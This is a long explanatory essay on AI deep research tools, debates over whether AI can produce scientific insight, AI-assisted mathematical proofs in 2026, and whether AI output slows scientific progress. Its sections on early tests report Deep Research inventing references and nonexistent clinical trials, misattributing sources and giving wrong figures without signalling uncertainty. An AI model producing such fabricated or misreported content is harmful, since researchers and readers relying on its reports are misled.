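# Deep Research, information and scientific insight: the arguments of Nathan Lambert and of the authors of AI Snake Oil

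## What Deep Research does, and who argued what about it

Deep Research is an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports with references. OpenAI released it on 2 February 2025. A user types in a question, and the agent works alone for 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report that may draw on hundreds of online sources. Google, Perplexity and others offer similar products, and "deep research" is now also the general name for them. The release revived the question of whether an AI system that gathers existing scientific knowledge this well can also add to it.

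### From prompt to report

The agent's core is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI used an early version of o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

OpenAI then trained this model for web research through reinforcement learning, in which the developer lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. According to the product's safety document, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some tasks had a single correct answer that a computer could check. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Somebody therefore already knew the answer to every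 task, or at least what a good one would look like. A second model, which also reasons in steps, graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric. The model learned to search, click, scroll and read files, to run small programs for calculations, and to turn back when a search found nothing useful. It also learned in training how to order these steps, rather than following a fixed script.

OpenAI published a worked example from chemistry when it launched Deep Research. The prompt comes from a researcher who wants to start measuring how glassy polymers (hard plastics) take up mixtures of gases. The researcher asks how mixtures differ from single gases, how the standard "dual-mode" model predicts the uptake of a mixture, and where its predictions go wrong. The answers must come from openly available sources.

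The agent began with a general search and opened an open-access journal article. Two equations there seemed to be images, so it looked for a PDF and for earlier papers with the same formulas. It checked the title and abstract of a paper from 1980. One search drifted towards superconducting cables, and later searches used narrower wording. The agent then tried several repositories, found measurements for carbon dioxide and methane in one particular polymer, chose a handful of sources to cite, drafted an outline and wrote the report. (Users do not see the raw chain of thought. A separate model, o3-mini, summarises it for them.)

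The finished report gives the dual-mode model for a single gas as

C = k·p + C′·b·p / (1 + b·p)

where C is the amount of gas in the plastic and p is the pressure. The first term counts gas that dissolves in the bulk of the material, and the second counts gas that lodges in microscopic voids, which gradually fill up. In a mixture the gases compete for the voids, so the plastic usually takes up less of each gas than it would if that gas were alone. The report adds a warning: several different sets of the constants k, C′ and b can fit the same single-gas measurements almost equally well and yet give very different predictions for a mixture. This is useful to someone who is setting up a laboratory, and OpenAI put the time saved at four hours. Like the equations, though, the warning came from published work.

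### What OpenAI claimed at the launch

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" in tens of minutes instead of many hours. It also made the larger claim that the product was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI expects to produce novel scientific research. OpenAI's reason was that the ability to synthesise knowledge is a prerequisite for creating new knowledge. That is a modest claim about synthesis, and OpenAI offered no example of a new result.

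Most of its evidence came from benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the model behind Deep Research answered 26.6% correctly. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, scored 9.1%, and GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, scored 3.3%. The 26.6% was a record in February 2025 and now mainly shows where AI stood at the time. Deep Research could also browse the web and run code during the test, so the comparison was not quite like for like.

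OpenAI's results on its own collection of expert-level tasks drew less attention. The pass rate rose as the agent made more searches and other tool calls, but the scales on OpenAI's charts end at 20 or 25%, so the agent failed most of the tasks. The time a task would take a person poorly predicted whether the agent would pass. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey uncertainty.

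### Early tests of its retrieval

Outside testers soon found all of these weaknesses. FutureSearch, an AI company, gave the agent six research tasks to which its staff already knew the answers, and reported the results in *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025). When asked for the highest reported score on Cybench, a test of AI agents' cybersecurity skills, the agent answered 17.5%, but the correct figure was 34.5%. FutureSearch says the agent favoured a number that several sources repeated over the most recent one. The agent also put excess deaths in the United Kingdom during the Covid pandemic at 2,730 per million instead of 3,473, after extrapolating from old data and looking for support on Reddit.

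Six tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, but two of them show that the agent could find the right document and still make a mistake. In one, it found the original source of a much-quoted estimate of the cost of cybercrime but credited the estimate to Statista, a website that republishes other people's data. In the other, it opened the best available report on the market for alternative meat but took its figure from a worse one.

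In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked one entry in a sample table from OpenAI's launch post. The table covered smartphones, a market he knows well, and gave iPhones 69% of the Japanese market and Android phones 31%. It cited two sources, Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, which overstates the share of iPhones, and even Statcounter had not shown 69% for more than a year. Statista had taken its data from a research firm whose figures were nearly the reverse, at 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A survey by a Japanese regulator put the split at 53% Android and 47% iPhone.

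Evans concludes from this that improving a table from 85% right to 91% right is no real help, because the reader still does not know which entries are wrong and has to check them all. Only a tool that made no mistakes would change that. The argument holds for tables of figures that a client will rely on. It is weaker for an expert who can spot errors at a glance, and Evans thinks such a person could cut the work on a long report from a couple of days to a couple of hours.

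Ophthalmologists in London ran the most relevant early test for science. In *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, Ong, Merle, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked four tools to write a review article on oculomics, the study of signs in the eye of disease elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's tool did best by a wide margin, and non-experts struggled to tell its article from one written by a human. But experts found that the article cited papers that do not exist, described clinical trials that never took place, and falsely stated that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval. In several places the tool had paraphrased older reviews instead of going back to the original studies.

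Besides accuracy, the experts complained about a lack of synthesis. One reviewer found none that might lead to new insights or research directions, and described the text as "essentially just paraphrasing previous articles". Another remarked, however, that most published reviews of this type also lack synthesis and are not as good as this one. The reviewers' comments also include a prediction that a mid-tier journal would readily accept the draft.

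### Why omissions are harder to catch

A reader can detect a false citation by looking up the paper and finding that it does not exist or does not support the claim. Omissions are harder to detect. As the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Deep research System Card*, a report may lack a crucial fact because the agent's searches did not turn it up, and nothing in the report will alert the reader to the omission.

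A reader needs some independent idea of what a report should contain to notice a gap in it. FutureSearch had one when it asked for a table of a security company's products, so it could tell that the agent's table, which looked complete, listed only 34 of 45. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski also had one when he asked the agent to collect data on antibody responses to a Covid variant, as he describes in *The shallowness of Deep Research*. It returned a thin table that missed the hundreds of measurements his own group had published the year before. A newcomer to either subject would probably not have noticed the gaps, and newcomers have the most to gain from a quick overview.

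### Literature search in 2026

Deep research tools have improved a good deal since then. At a March 2026 event, transcribed in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao said that literature search with such tools had become "really, really good" and had overtaken traditional search. He had not yet found AI useful for the deepest work on a problem, for which he would turn to pen and paper or a colleague.

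Some of the progress came from better engineering. Aaron Tay, who tests academic search tools and writes about them for librarians, explained in August 2025 how a tool can nearly eliminate invented references. The software attaches an identifier to every passage it retrieves. The language model may cite only these identifiers, and an ordinary program later replaces each one with the full reference. If the model makes up an identifier, the program finds no match and flags it. This check does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. Tay reported in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that, in studies, even the best tools had adequate support for only about 80% of their cited claims. He advised using the reports as a map of an unfamiliar field and then reading the papers, so that a single error does little harm.

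Omissions remain a problem. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tried to have AI models reproduce an expert review of how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Given the 18 source papers and detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 extracted 95.7% of the values and experimental conditions correctly, and the models also exposed several mistakes in the experts' dataset. But deep research agents that had to find the papers themselves either missed references or invented them, and most produced results that diverged from the experts' dataset.

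Another benchmark, *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), is especially relevant to scientific insight because it concerns the papers that inspired new research. Agents had more trouble finding and selecting these papers than understanding them. About half of the papers never appeared in any search that an agent ran, and the agents dropped many that did appear. Of the inspiring papers among the top 100 results of a standard retrieval system, a deep research agent kept only 48% near the top of its own ranking. When agents did rank such a paper highly, they usually explained its importance in the same way as the scientists who had built on it.

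None of this contradicts Tao, because traditional search performs poorly. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that a deep research system located roughly ten times the share of relevant papers that simple keyword queries did. It also cautions against treating human reference lists as the correct answer, since authors cite software and classic papers that have little to do with the topic. That objection applies less to the heart-muscle test, where the missing papers contained measurements the review needed.

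### Lambert's essay

Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science* (2025), he argued that Deep Research and similar tools greatly accelerate science by gathering information and speeding up routine work, but do not produce insight. He called current AI tools "extremely powerful and efficient computing engines, not insight engines", and did not expect this ever to change fundamentally.

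Lambert's argument did not depend on the retrieval errors of early 2025. He recommended Deep Research to anyone in knowledge-intensive work. He complained of low-quality search results, wordy prose and an inability to read charts, but considered these problems solvable. So neither FutureSearch's wrong percentages nor the better literature search of 2026 is evidence about whether he was right. The ophthalmologists' reviewer came much closer to his point by noting the lack of new directions for research.

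The essay appeared on 12 February 2025, according to the archive of Lambert's newsletter. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which they have since renamed. They did not write this essay, and their list of posts has no entries between 18 December 2024 and 15 April 2025. *Could AI slow science?*, their essay on a related subject, followed on 16 July 2025 and asks why scientific output can grow while progress does not.

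Lambert never defines "insight", and the word can mean several things. It can mean discovery, a new and correct result, whoever or whatever finds it. It can also mean understanding, a person's grasp of why a result holds and what else it bears on. Scientists often use it to mean what they call taste, the judgement to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. These need not go together, so an AI system might make discoveries that nobody understands, or solve problems that only a person would have thought to pose.

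## Can a system trained on existing knowledge make discoveries?

Lambert starts with a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Patel asked why language models, which have memorised almost all recorded human knowledge, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". A person who remembered that much would probably notice a few such connections.

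Lambert explains the absence with a remark from a pseudonymous Twitter account: "To an LLM, a novel discovery is indistinguishable from an error." An LLM, or large language model, learns to predict text, so a false sentence and a true sentence that nobody has yet written may both look improbable to it. On this view the model has nothing else to go on. Lambert adds that letting models work in a laboratory would not remove the limitation, though he does not say why. The argument then runs:

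1. Language models hold most of what people have written down, yet they have made no discovery.
2. A model cannot tell a new discovery from an error.
3. So these systems process information but do not produce insight, and better versions of them will not either.

Lambert concedes that AI tools greatly speed up "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for work on the accepted problems of a field, as opposed to the rare revolutions that replace its basic ideas. He thinks much of science is of this kind. He also thinks Deep Research can probably condense many noisy ideas and experiments into a clear trend. And he accepts that some specialised projects have succeeded, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Those projects needed a field with good numerical data, a great deal of computing power and talent, and people who knew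 which problem to pick. He expected that within a few years a scientist's impact would depend only on access to the best tools, knowledge of their gaps and the ability to ask the right questions, which he associates with insight.

### The 1905 experiment

Lambert's essay describes how Ross Taylor, an AI researcher he had interviewed, would test whether a model can get beyond its training data. Taylor would train a language model only on documents written up to 1905, the year Albert Einstein published four famous papers. He would then prompt it to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, or to come up with special relativity. Taylor had never had the computing power to try this. Lambert called it difficult but not impossible.

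The experiment depends on the cut-off date because an ordinary model has read countless accounts of relativity and can reproduce the theory from memory. A model trained on no text after 1905, and on none of Einstein's own papers, would have to work from the physics available to Einstein. If it succeeded, it would show that training on existing knowledge does not confine a model to that knowledge, even when the task is to change a field's basic ideas.

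A failure would be harder to interpret. The model might be too weak, because far less text survives from before 1905 than developers use to train a modern model. The prompt could also give away part of the discovery. Someone who asks what follows if light has the same speed for every observer already knows which question to pursue, and much of Einstein's achievement lay in taking that question seriously.

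A commenter on the Interconnects essay pointed to a small version of the test, a 2019 materials science study that used word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Embeddings computed from papers published up to a certain date predicted pairings of materials and properties that scientists discovered only later. So the literature contains connections that nobody has noticed, and a program far simpler than a chatbot can find some of them. But matching a known material to a known property is a much smaller discovery than relativity, and the commenter had seen no follow-up to the study.

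### Other replies to the essay

A philosopher of science objected to Lambert's use of Kuhn, commenting that most philosophers and historians of science now see Kuhn's work as problematic and superseded. Lambert replied that he had drafted passages arguing that Kuhn's description does not apply to science with AI, but did not have enough substance to feel confident in them. The objection does little to weaken his argument, which depends only on the difference between solving a field's accepted problems and changing its ideas. One can accept that distinction without accepting Kuhn's account of how revolutions happen.

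Another commenter rejected the demand that a model should generate insight by itself. The commenter thought that people who make this demand are projecting their ideas about human intelligence onto "a bunch of weights", and that the test should be whether people reach insights using the tools. Many scientists worked with AI in this way in 2025. If discoveries in general are also made this way, an expert's idea should be behind each one that involves AI.

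One short comment stated the central problem: "We don't have a verifier for new ideas." It turned out that people largely do have one in mathematics.

### Old solutions to Erdős problems

The first big claim of discovery after the essay seemed to support Lambert's view. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that calling a problem "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

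This was good information retrieval, and it helped Bloom update his list, but it was not discovery, because the proofs were correct but not new. Checking a proof cannot reveal whether somebody else found it first. Establishing that requires a thorough search of the literature, or a problem so famous that a solution could hardly have gone unnoticed.

### New results in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, so that for any fixed δ > 0 it stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. To disprove this, the model had to show that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit. The Decoder reported that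 month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers as saying that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. This comes close to what Patel had asked for, which was a new connection that a model made from knowledge it already had.

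By July, Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as one that turns any three numbers into three others. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Fable's counterexample has a constant nonzero determinant but sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published that month, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

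Larger results followed in the autumn. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), OpenAI used an internal model in September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, about how liquids and gases flow, and spent millions of dollars on computing. In October, the company published hundreds more proofs at once. Tao called one of them, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, and predicted that a team of humans and AI might settle the full hypothesis by 2050.

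It took about a month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line with real part 1/2 in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The zeros govern how irregularly the primes occur. If they all lie on the line, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x.

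*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

- The hard step puts a ceiling on certain weighted sums over the primes, after subtracting their expected values. The ceiling is x^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, and it holds at every x from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large values of Y.
- A zero to the right of the line would push the sums through this ceiling, so there is no such zero.
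- The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Anthropic had earlier announced a weaker result on the same hypothesis. According to the number theorist Youness Lamzouri's announcement of a talk in Bonn, an internal research version of Claude showed that more than 67.25% of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that the function does not vanish to a higher order there. That was a breakthrough, but it left open whether the remaining zeros also lie on the line, which the November proof shows they do.

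Alpöge contributed substantially to the November proof. He took two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and chose where to apply them. Only then did Claude "far outpace" him, as he put it in his announcement. A reader who thinks that users supply the insight could fairly cite this case. OpenAI's October release is harder to explain that way. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes, from Quanta's reporting, that most of the release's 377 results came from a single prompt. People had posed the problems and written the mathematics the model drew on, but nobody guided it step by step through most of the proofs.

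### How an outside check separates discoveries from errors

Specialists understood little of the outline that Alpöge published with his proof. One told Quanta Magazine that "it reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the only reason to take it seriously was that the proof existed in Lean. So this discovery also looked much like an error to a human expert.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a formal proof spells out every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps according to fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it plausible. A model can therefore try many arguments, most of them wrong, and keep whatever passes, without having to recognise a discovery itself. The remark about errors does not describe a model combined with a proof checker,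 though it may be fair for a model on its own.

Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written. Nobody could check it for mistakes by reading it. With such a proof, the code proving something other than the theorem in its title is a greater risk than the kernel accepting a bad step. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the answers the day after the release.

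Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Next, the code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did and that they got the same exported proof file. The final theorem also has to be the intended one, because a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines of code could make it trivially true. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match. Finally, the proof must not exploit a bug in the kernel, Lean's own proof checker. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

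On the day of the announcement, before these checks were complete, a group of mathematicians objected in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could confirm the proof with full certainty or reasonably claim to understand it. The checks have since resolved the first objection, but they don't address whether anyone understands the proof.

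A Lean check also verifies only the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose October paper Torres summarises, showed that the Lean proof OpenAI published with its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so the check was no reason to trust the written proof. The Riemann result avoided this problem because Alpöge released only the Lean code.

There is also some evidence that models can detect errors without a formal checker. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems in it with the help of various AI models.

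### Is there a readable proof?

As of early December 2026, nobody had published a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician could read. Alpöge first said the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

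The most substantial attempt at a readable account is *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working draft. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft derives the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. A reader can follow how the theorem follows from the inequality, but has to trust the Lean code for the proof of the inequality itself, which is the hard part.

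Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of the code with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the shorter version through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected, so a proof of ordinary length may well follow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, according to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December.

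The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede take a harder line in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share, understand and gain insight from. On that definition, Alpöge and Claude have not yet proved anything, and Lambert was right. But the definition replaces the question of discovery with one about understanding, and nobody knew in October that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

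### Beyond mathematics

The claim that models had made no discoveries was defensible when Lambert wrote, but it is now false. Even if models cannot tell a discovery from an error, that no longer supports his conclusion in mathematics, because there they do not have to.

Lambert could reply that all of this is normal science. People posed these problems in 1859, 1939 and 1946, and Kuhn used the term for solving accepted problems, however famous. The reply is consistent with the essay, but it greatly narrows the conclusion, because "insight" would then cover only new basic ideas or new questions and would exclude a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The results of 2026 do not show that AI systems can produce such ideas or questions, and Taylor's experiment would be a better test of whether they can.

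How far the success will spread to other fields depends largely on how well results there can be checked. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That is plausible, but few tests outside mathematics and programming are as definite as a proof check by the Lean kernel. An experiment can take months, and its result can be wrong.

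A program that dropped every idea that failed its first experimental test might well have dropped Einstein's theory of relativity. Within a year of his 1905 paper on the theory, Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict it, and physicists needed several more years to resolve the conflict. Einstein also published his equation for the photoelectric effect in 1905, and Robert Millikan confirmed it only about a decade later.

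Lambert was therefore too quick to say that a laboratory does not help. A laboratory provides an outside check, as Lean does, though a slower and less reliable one. A model can be wrong thousands of times for each success and still be useful if each test takes little time or work. But when a test takes three months and a technician, somebody has to decide which few ideas to test, and a model that cannot tell a promising idea from a mistake is a poor guide. AlphaFold largely avoided this difficulty because laboratories had spent decades measuring protein structures, so its developers could compare predictions with known answers. Most open questions in science have no such collection of measurements.

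## Does more scientific output mean more understanding?

People cannot yet read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it has given mathematicians a result without much understanding. Sixteen months before the proof appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that science as a whole has a similar problem. Scientists publish more every year, but progress has not kept pace, and they expected AI to widen the gap.

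Lambert doubts that models can have insights. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more output removes whatever is holding science back, so they would still worry even if models could have insights. They compare AI companies, funders and policymakers to road builders who add lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

### The production-progress paradox

The total number of published papers doubles about every 12 years, and the number of people writing them is growing even faster. The seven largest funders, led by the United States and China, quadrupled their spending on research and development between 2000 and 2021. Yet by the available measures, progress has stayed flat or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox.

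They use "progress" to mean better understanding. Until the mid-twentieth century, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. More papers on cooling would have helped them much less than the idea that continents move.

Nobody can measure such progress directly, so the essay relies on five indirect measures:

- Disruption: Park and colleagues looked at whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite the sources it drew on. If they do not, the paper counts as disruptive, because it seems to have become a new starting point. The number of breakthroughs on this measure has stayed roughly constant, so their share of all papers has fallen.
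- New terms: Milojević counted the unique phrases in the titles of papers, since new ideas often need new names. The count rose until the early 2000s and then stagnated.
- Scientists' opinions: Collison and Nielsen asked researchers to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The researchers rated the older ones about as important as the newer ones.
- The age of prize-winning work: Clancy found that 90% of the discoveries honoured with a Nobel Prize in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015 the figure was 50%.
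- Output per researcher: Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers in a field with a practical result, such as crop yields, life expectancy or the density of computer chips.

Bloom and colleagues' method rests on a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If crop yields keep growing by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers doubles, each researcher contributes half as much as before. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in agriculture, medicine and semiconductors.

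### Disputes over the slowdown

Critics have mostly attacked the disruption measure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that citation habits change over time and that AlphaFold does not count as disruptive. Holst and colleagues raised a more serious problem in 2024. A paper with no references in the database automatically gets the highest possible score, because later papers cannot cite sources that the database does not list. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to the falling share of such papers over time, and say that a plotting mistake had hidden them. When a reader of the essay raised this reanalysis, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they found Park's response to it broadly convincing. They still called the original finding preliminary and said they had given five lines of evidence for that reason.

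The other measures have weaknesses too. Clancy's figures could mean that prize committees now take longer to recognise great work. Bloom and colleagues found that progress per researcher has declined, but overall progress could still be steady or even rising. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that the decline relative to inputs is very clear but the overall trend is less so.

If the only problem is that each researcher contributes less progress than before, a very large number of cheap AI researchers could still speed science up. AI would slow science only if the extra output reduced research productivity faster than AI added research effort. All five measures describe science before AI systems could do much research, so they cannot establish whether this will happen.

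### How AI could widen the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the idea that the sheer number of papers is itself a cause of the slowdown. They give less weight to the common explanation that scientists have already answered the easy questions. They think this explains part of the slowdown at most, because new fields keep opening up and physicists in the 1890s wrongly thought their own subject was nearly finished.

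Scientists can read only so many papers a year. Chu and Evans found that when a field publishes a great deal, attention goes to papers that are already well known, and new ideas are less likely to get noticed. Universities add to the problem by judging researchers on papers and grants, which are easier to count than progress. Peter Higgs, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said he would not have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. A tool that makes papers easier to write helps researchers raise their counts, but the extra papers make the important ones harder to find.

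AI also makes it easier to publish mistakes. Most uses of AI in science involve writing software, which scientists often do badly and peer reviewers rarely check. Researchers promised to share their data and code in 1,800 biomedical papers, but shared nothing for 93% of them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

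Even an accurate model can hold a field back. In a *Nature* comment in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated this with the old Earth-centred model of the universe. Astronomers kept its predictions accurate by adding epicycles, small extra circles in the planets' paths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the Sun-centred model replaced it because it was simpler, not because it predicted better. They fear that AI will supply the equivalent of epicycles in many fields and so keep wrong theories alive. Vafa and colleagues give a modern example. They trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it learned to predict orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

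Copernicus's sun-centered model also used epicycles, and Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits partly because his best circular model missed the observed position of Mars by a small angle. Trying to predict accurately can therefore lead to a better theory, if someone asks why a prediction failed instead of just patching the model.

Finally, the essay argues that AI could reduce learning, because scientists usually come to understand a subject by working on its problems. Narayanan and Kapoor compare skipping that work to using a forklift at the gym. Their best example is the mathematician William Thurston, who proved the most important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians then left the field, although many good questions remained, because Thurston's papers were hard to read and few important theorems seemed to be left to prove, which is what mathematicians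 get credit for. An AI system that solves hundreds of problems at once could drive researchers out of a field in the same way. The argument is strongest in pure mathematics, where understanding is the goal, and much weaker in weather forecasting, where people mainly want the forecast.

### Proposed remedies

Narayanan and Kapoor want scientists to learn better software engineering and to avoid using AI as a crutch. They expect this advice to have little effect, because current rewards make it sensible for researchers to publish as much as possible. They would rather universities gave career credit only for papers that are hard to automate, such as those proposing new theories. They also want more money for research on science itself, which now gets a fraction of a percent of science funding.

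Narayanan and Kapoor ask AI developers to build tools that find errors in scientific code instead of "yet another literature review tool". They also want evaluators to ask how a tool affects its user's understanding, and whether wide adoption would draw even more attention to famous papers. Evaluators now ask only whether a tool saves time without lowering quality. One example is OpenAI's estimate that Deep Research saved four hours on the gas question.

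### Can AI relieve the real constraint?

A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay objected that it dealt with the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders whose predictions it disputed were talking about very different future systems. Models have improved greatly since then. But better models also produce more results, and the essay is about what happens to results once people have them.

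A stronger objection is that AI can also help with the checking and reading. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that use AI to find flaws in papers, and think such tools could be part of the solution. Encouragingly, readers using AI reported problems in Masullo's long draft proof within hours. Checking at that speed would remove part of the bottleneck, but journals and universities would have to reward people for doing it.

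AI might also help if the slowdown has a different cause. *and the great gears begin to turn*, an essay on AI and research, attributes it to the "burden of knowledge", meaning that scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute. Scientists now make half of all pioneering contributions after the age of 40. If this burden is the main obstacle, a tool that summarises a literature well addresses it directly, but only if scientists learn from the summaries.

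Economists disagree about how far such help will go. Charles Jones thinks that once machines can produce ideas, the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit economic growth, which could then speed up dramatically. Daron Acemoglu left revolutionary changes to science out of his estimate of AI's economic effects because he thought them unlikely within ten years. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Jones is describing a possibility and Acemoglu is making a near-term forecast. The mathematics done in 2026 makes machines that can produce ideas look much closer. *AI in Science*, an economics working paper, takes a middle position. It divides research into stages and treats AI as a better way to search through combinations, with human judgement still indispensable for some tasks, especially where data are scarce.

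### A study of 41 million papers

The largest study so far of AI's effect on research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model they trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

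To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together in an abstract space. They then drew random batches of papers and calculated what they call knowledge extent:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of the batch, so KE is the distance from c to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another, which suggests many people were working separately on the same popular topic.

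These results fit the account of Narayanan and Kapoor, who had cited an earlier version of the study. But the 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and AI papers are too rare in the data to have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Some of the difference may come from wording, because abstracts that all mention neural networks will look alike even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and that overlapping work can help by confirming results. Most of the AI in their data is older machine learning, not chatbots or agents.

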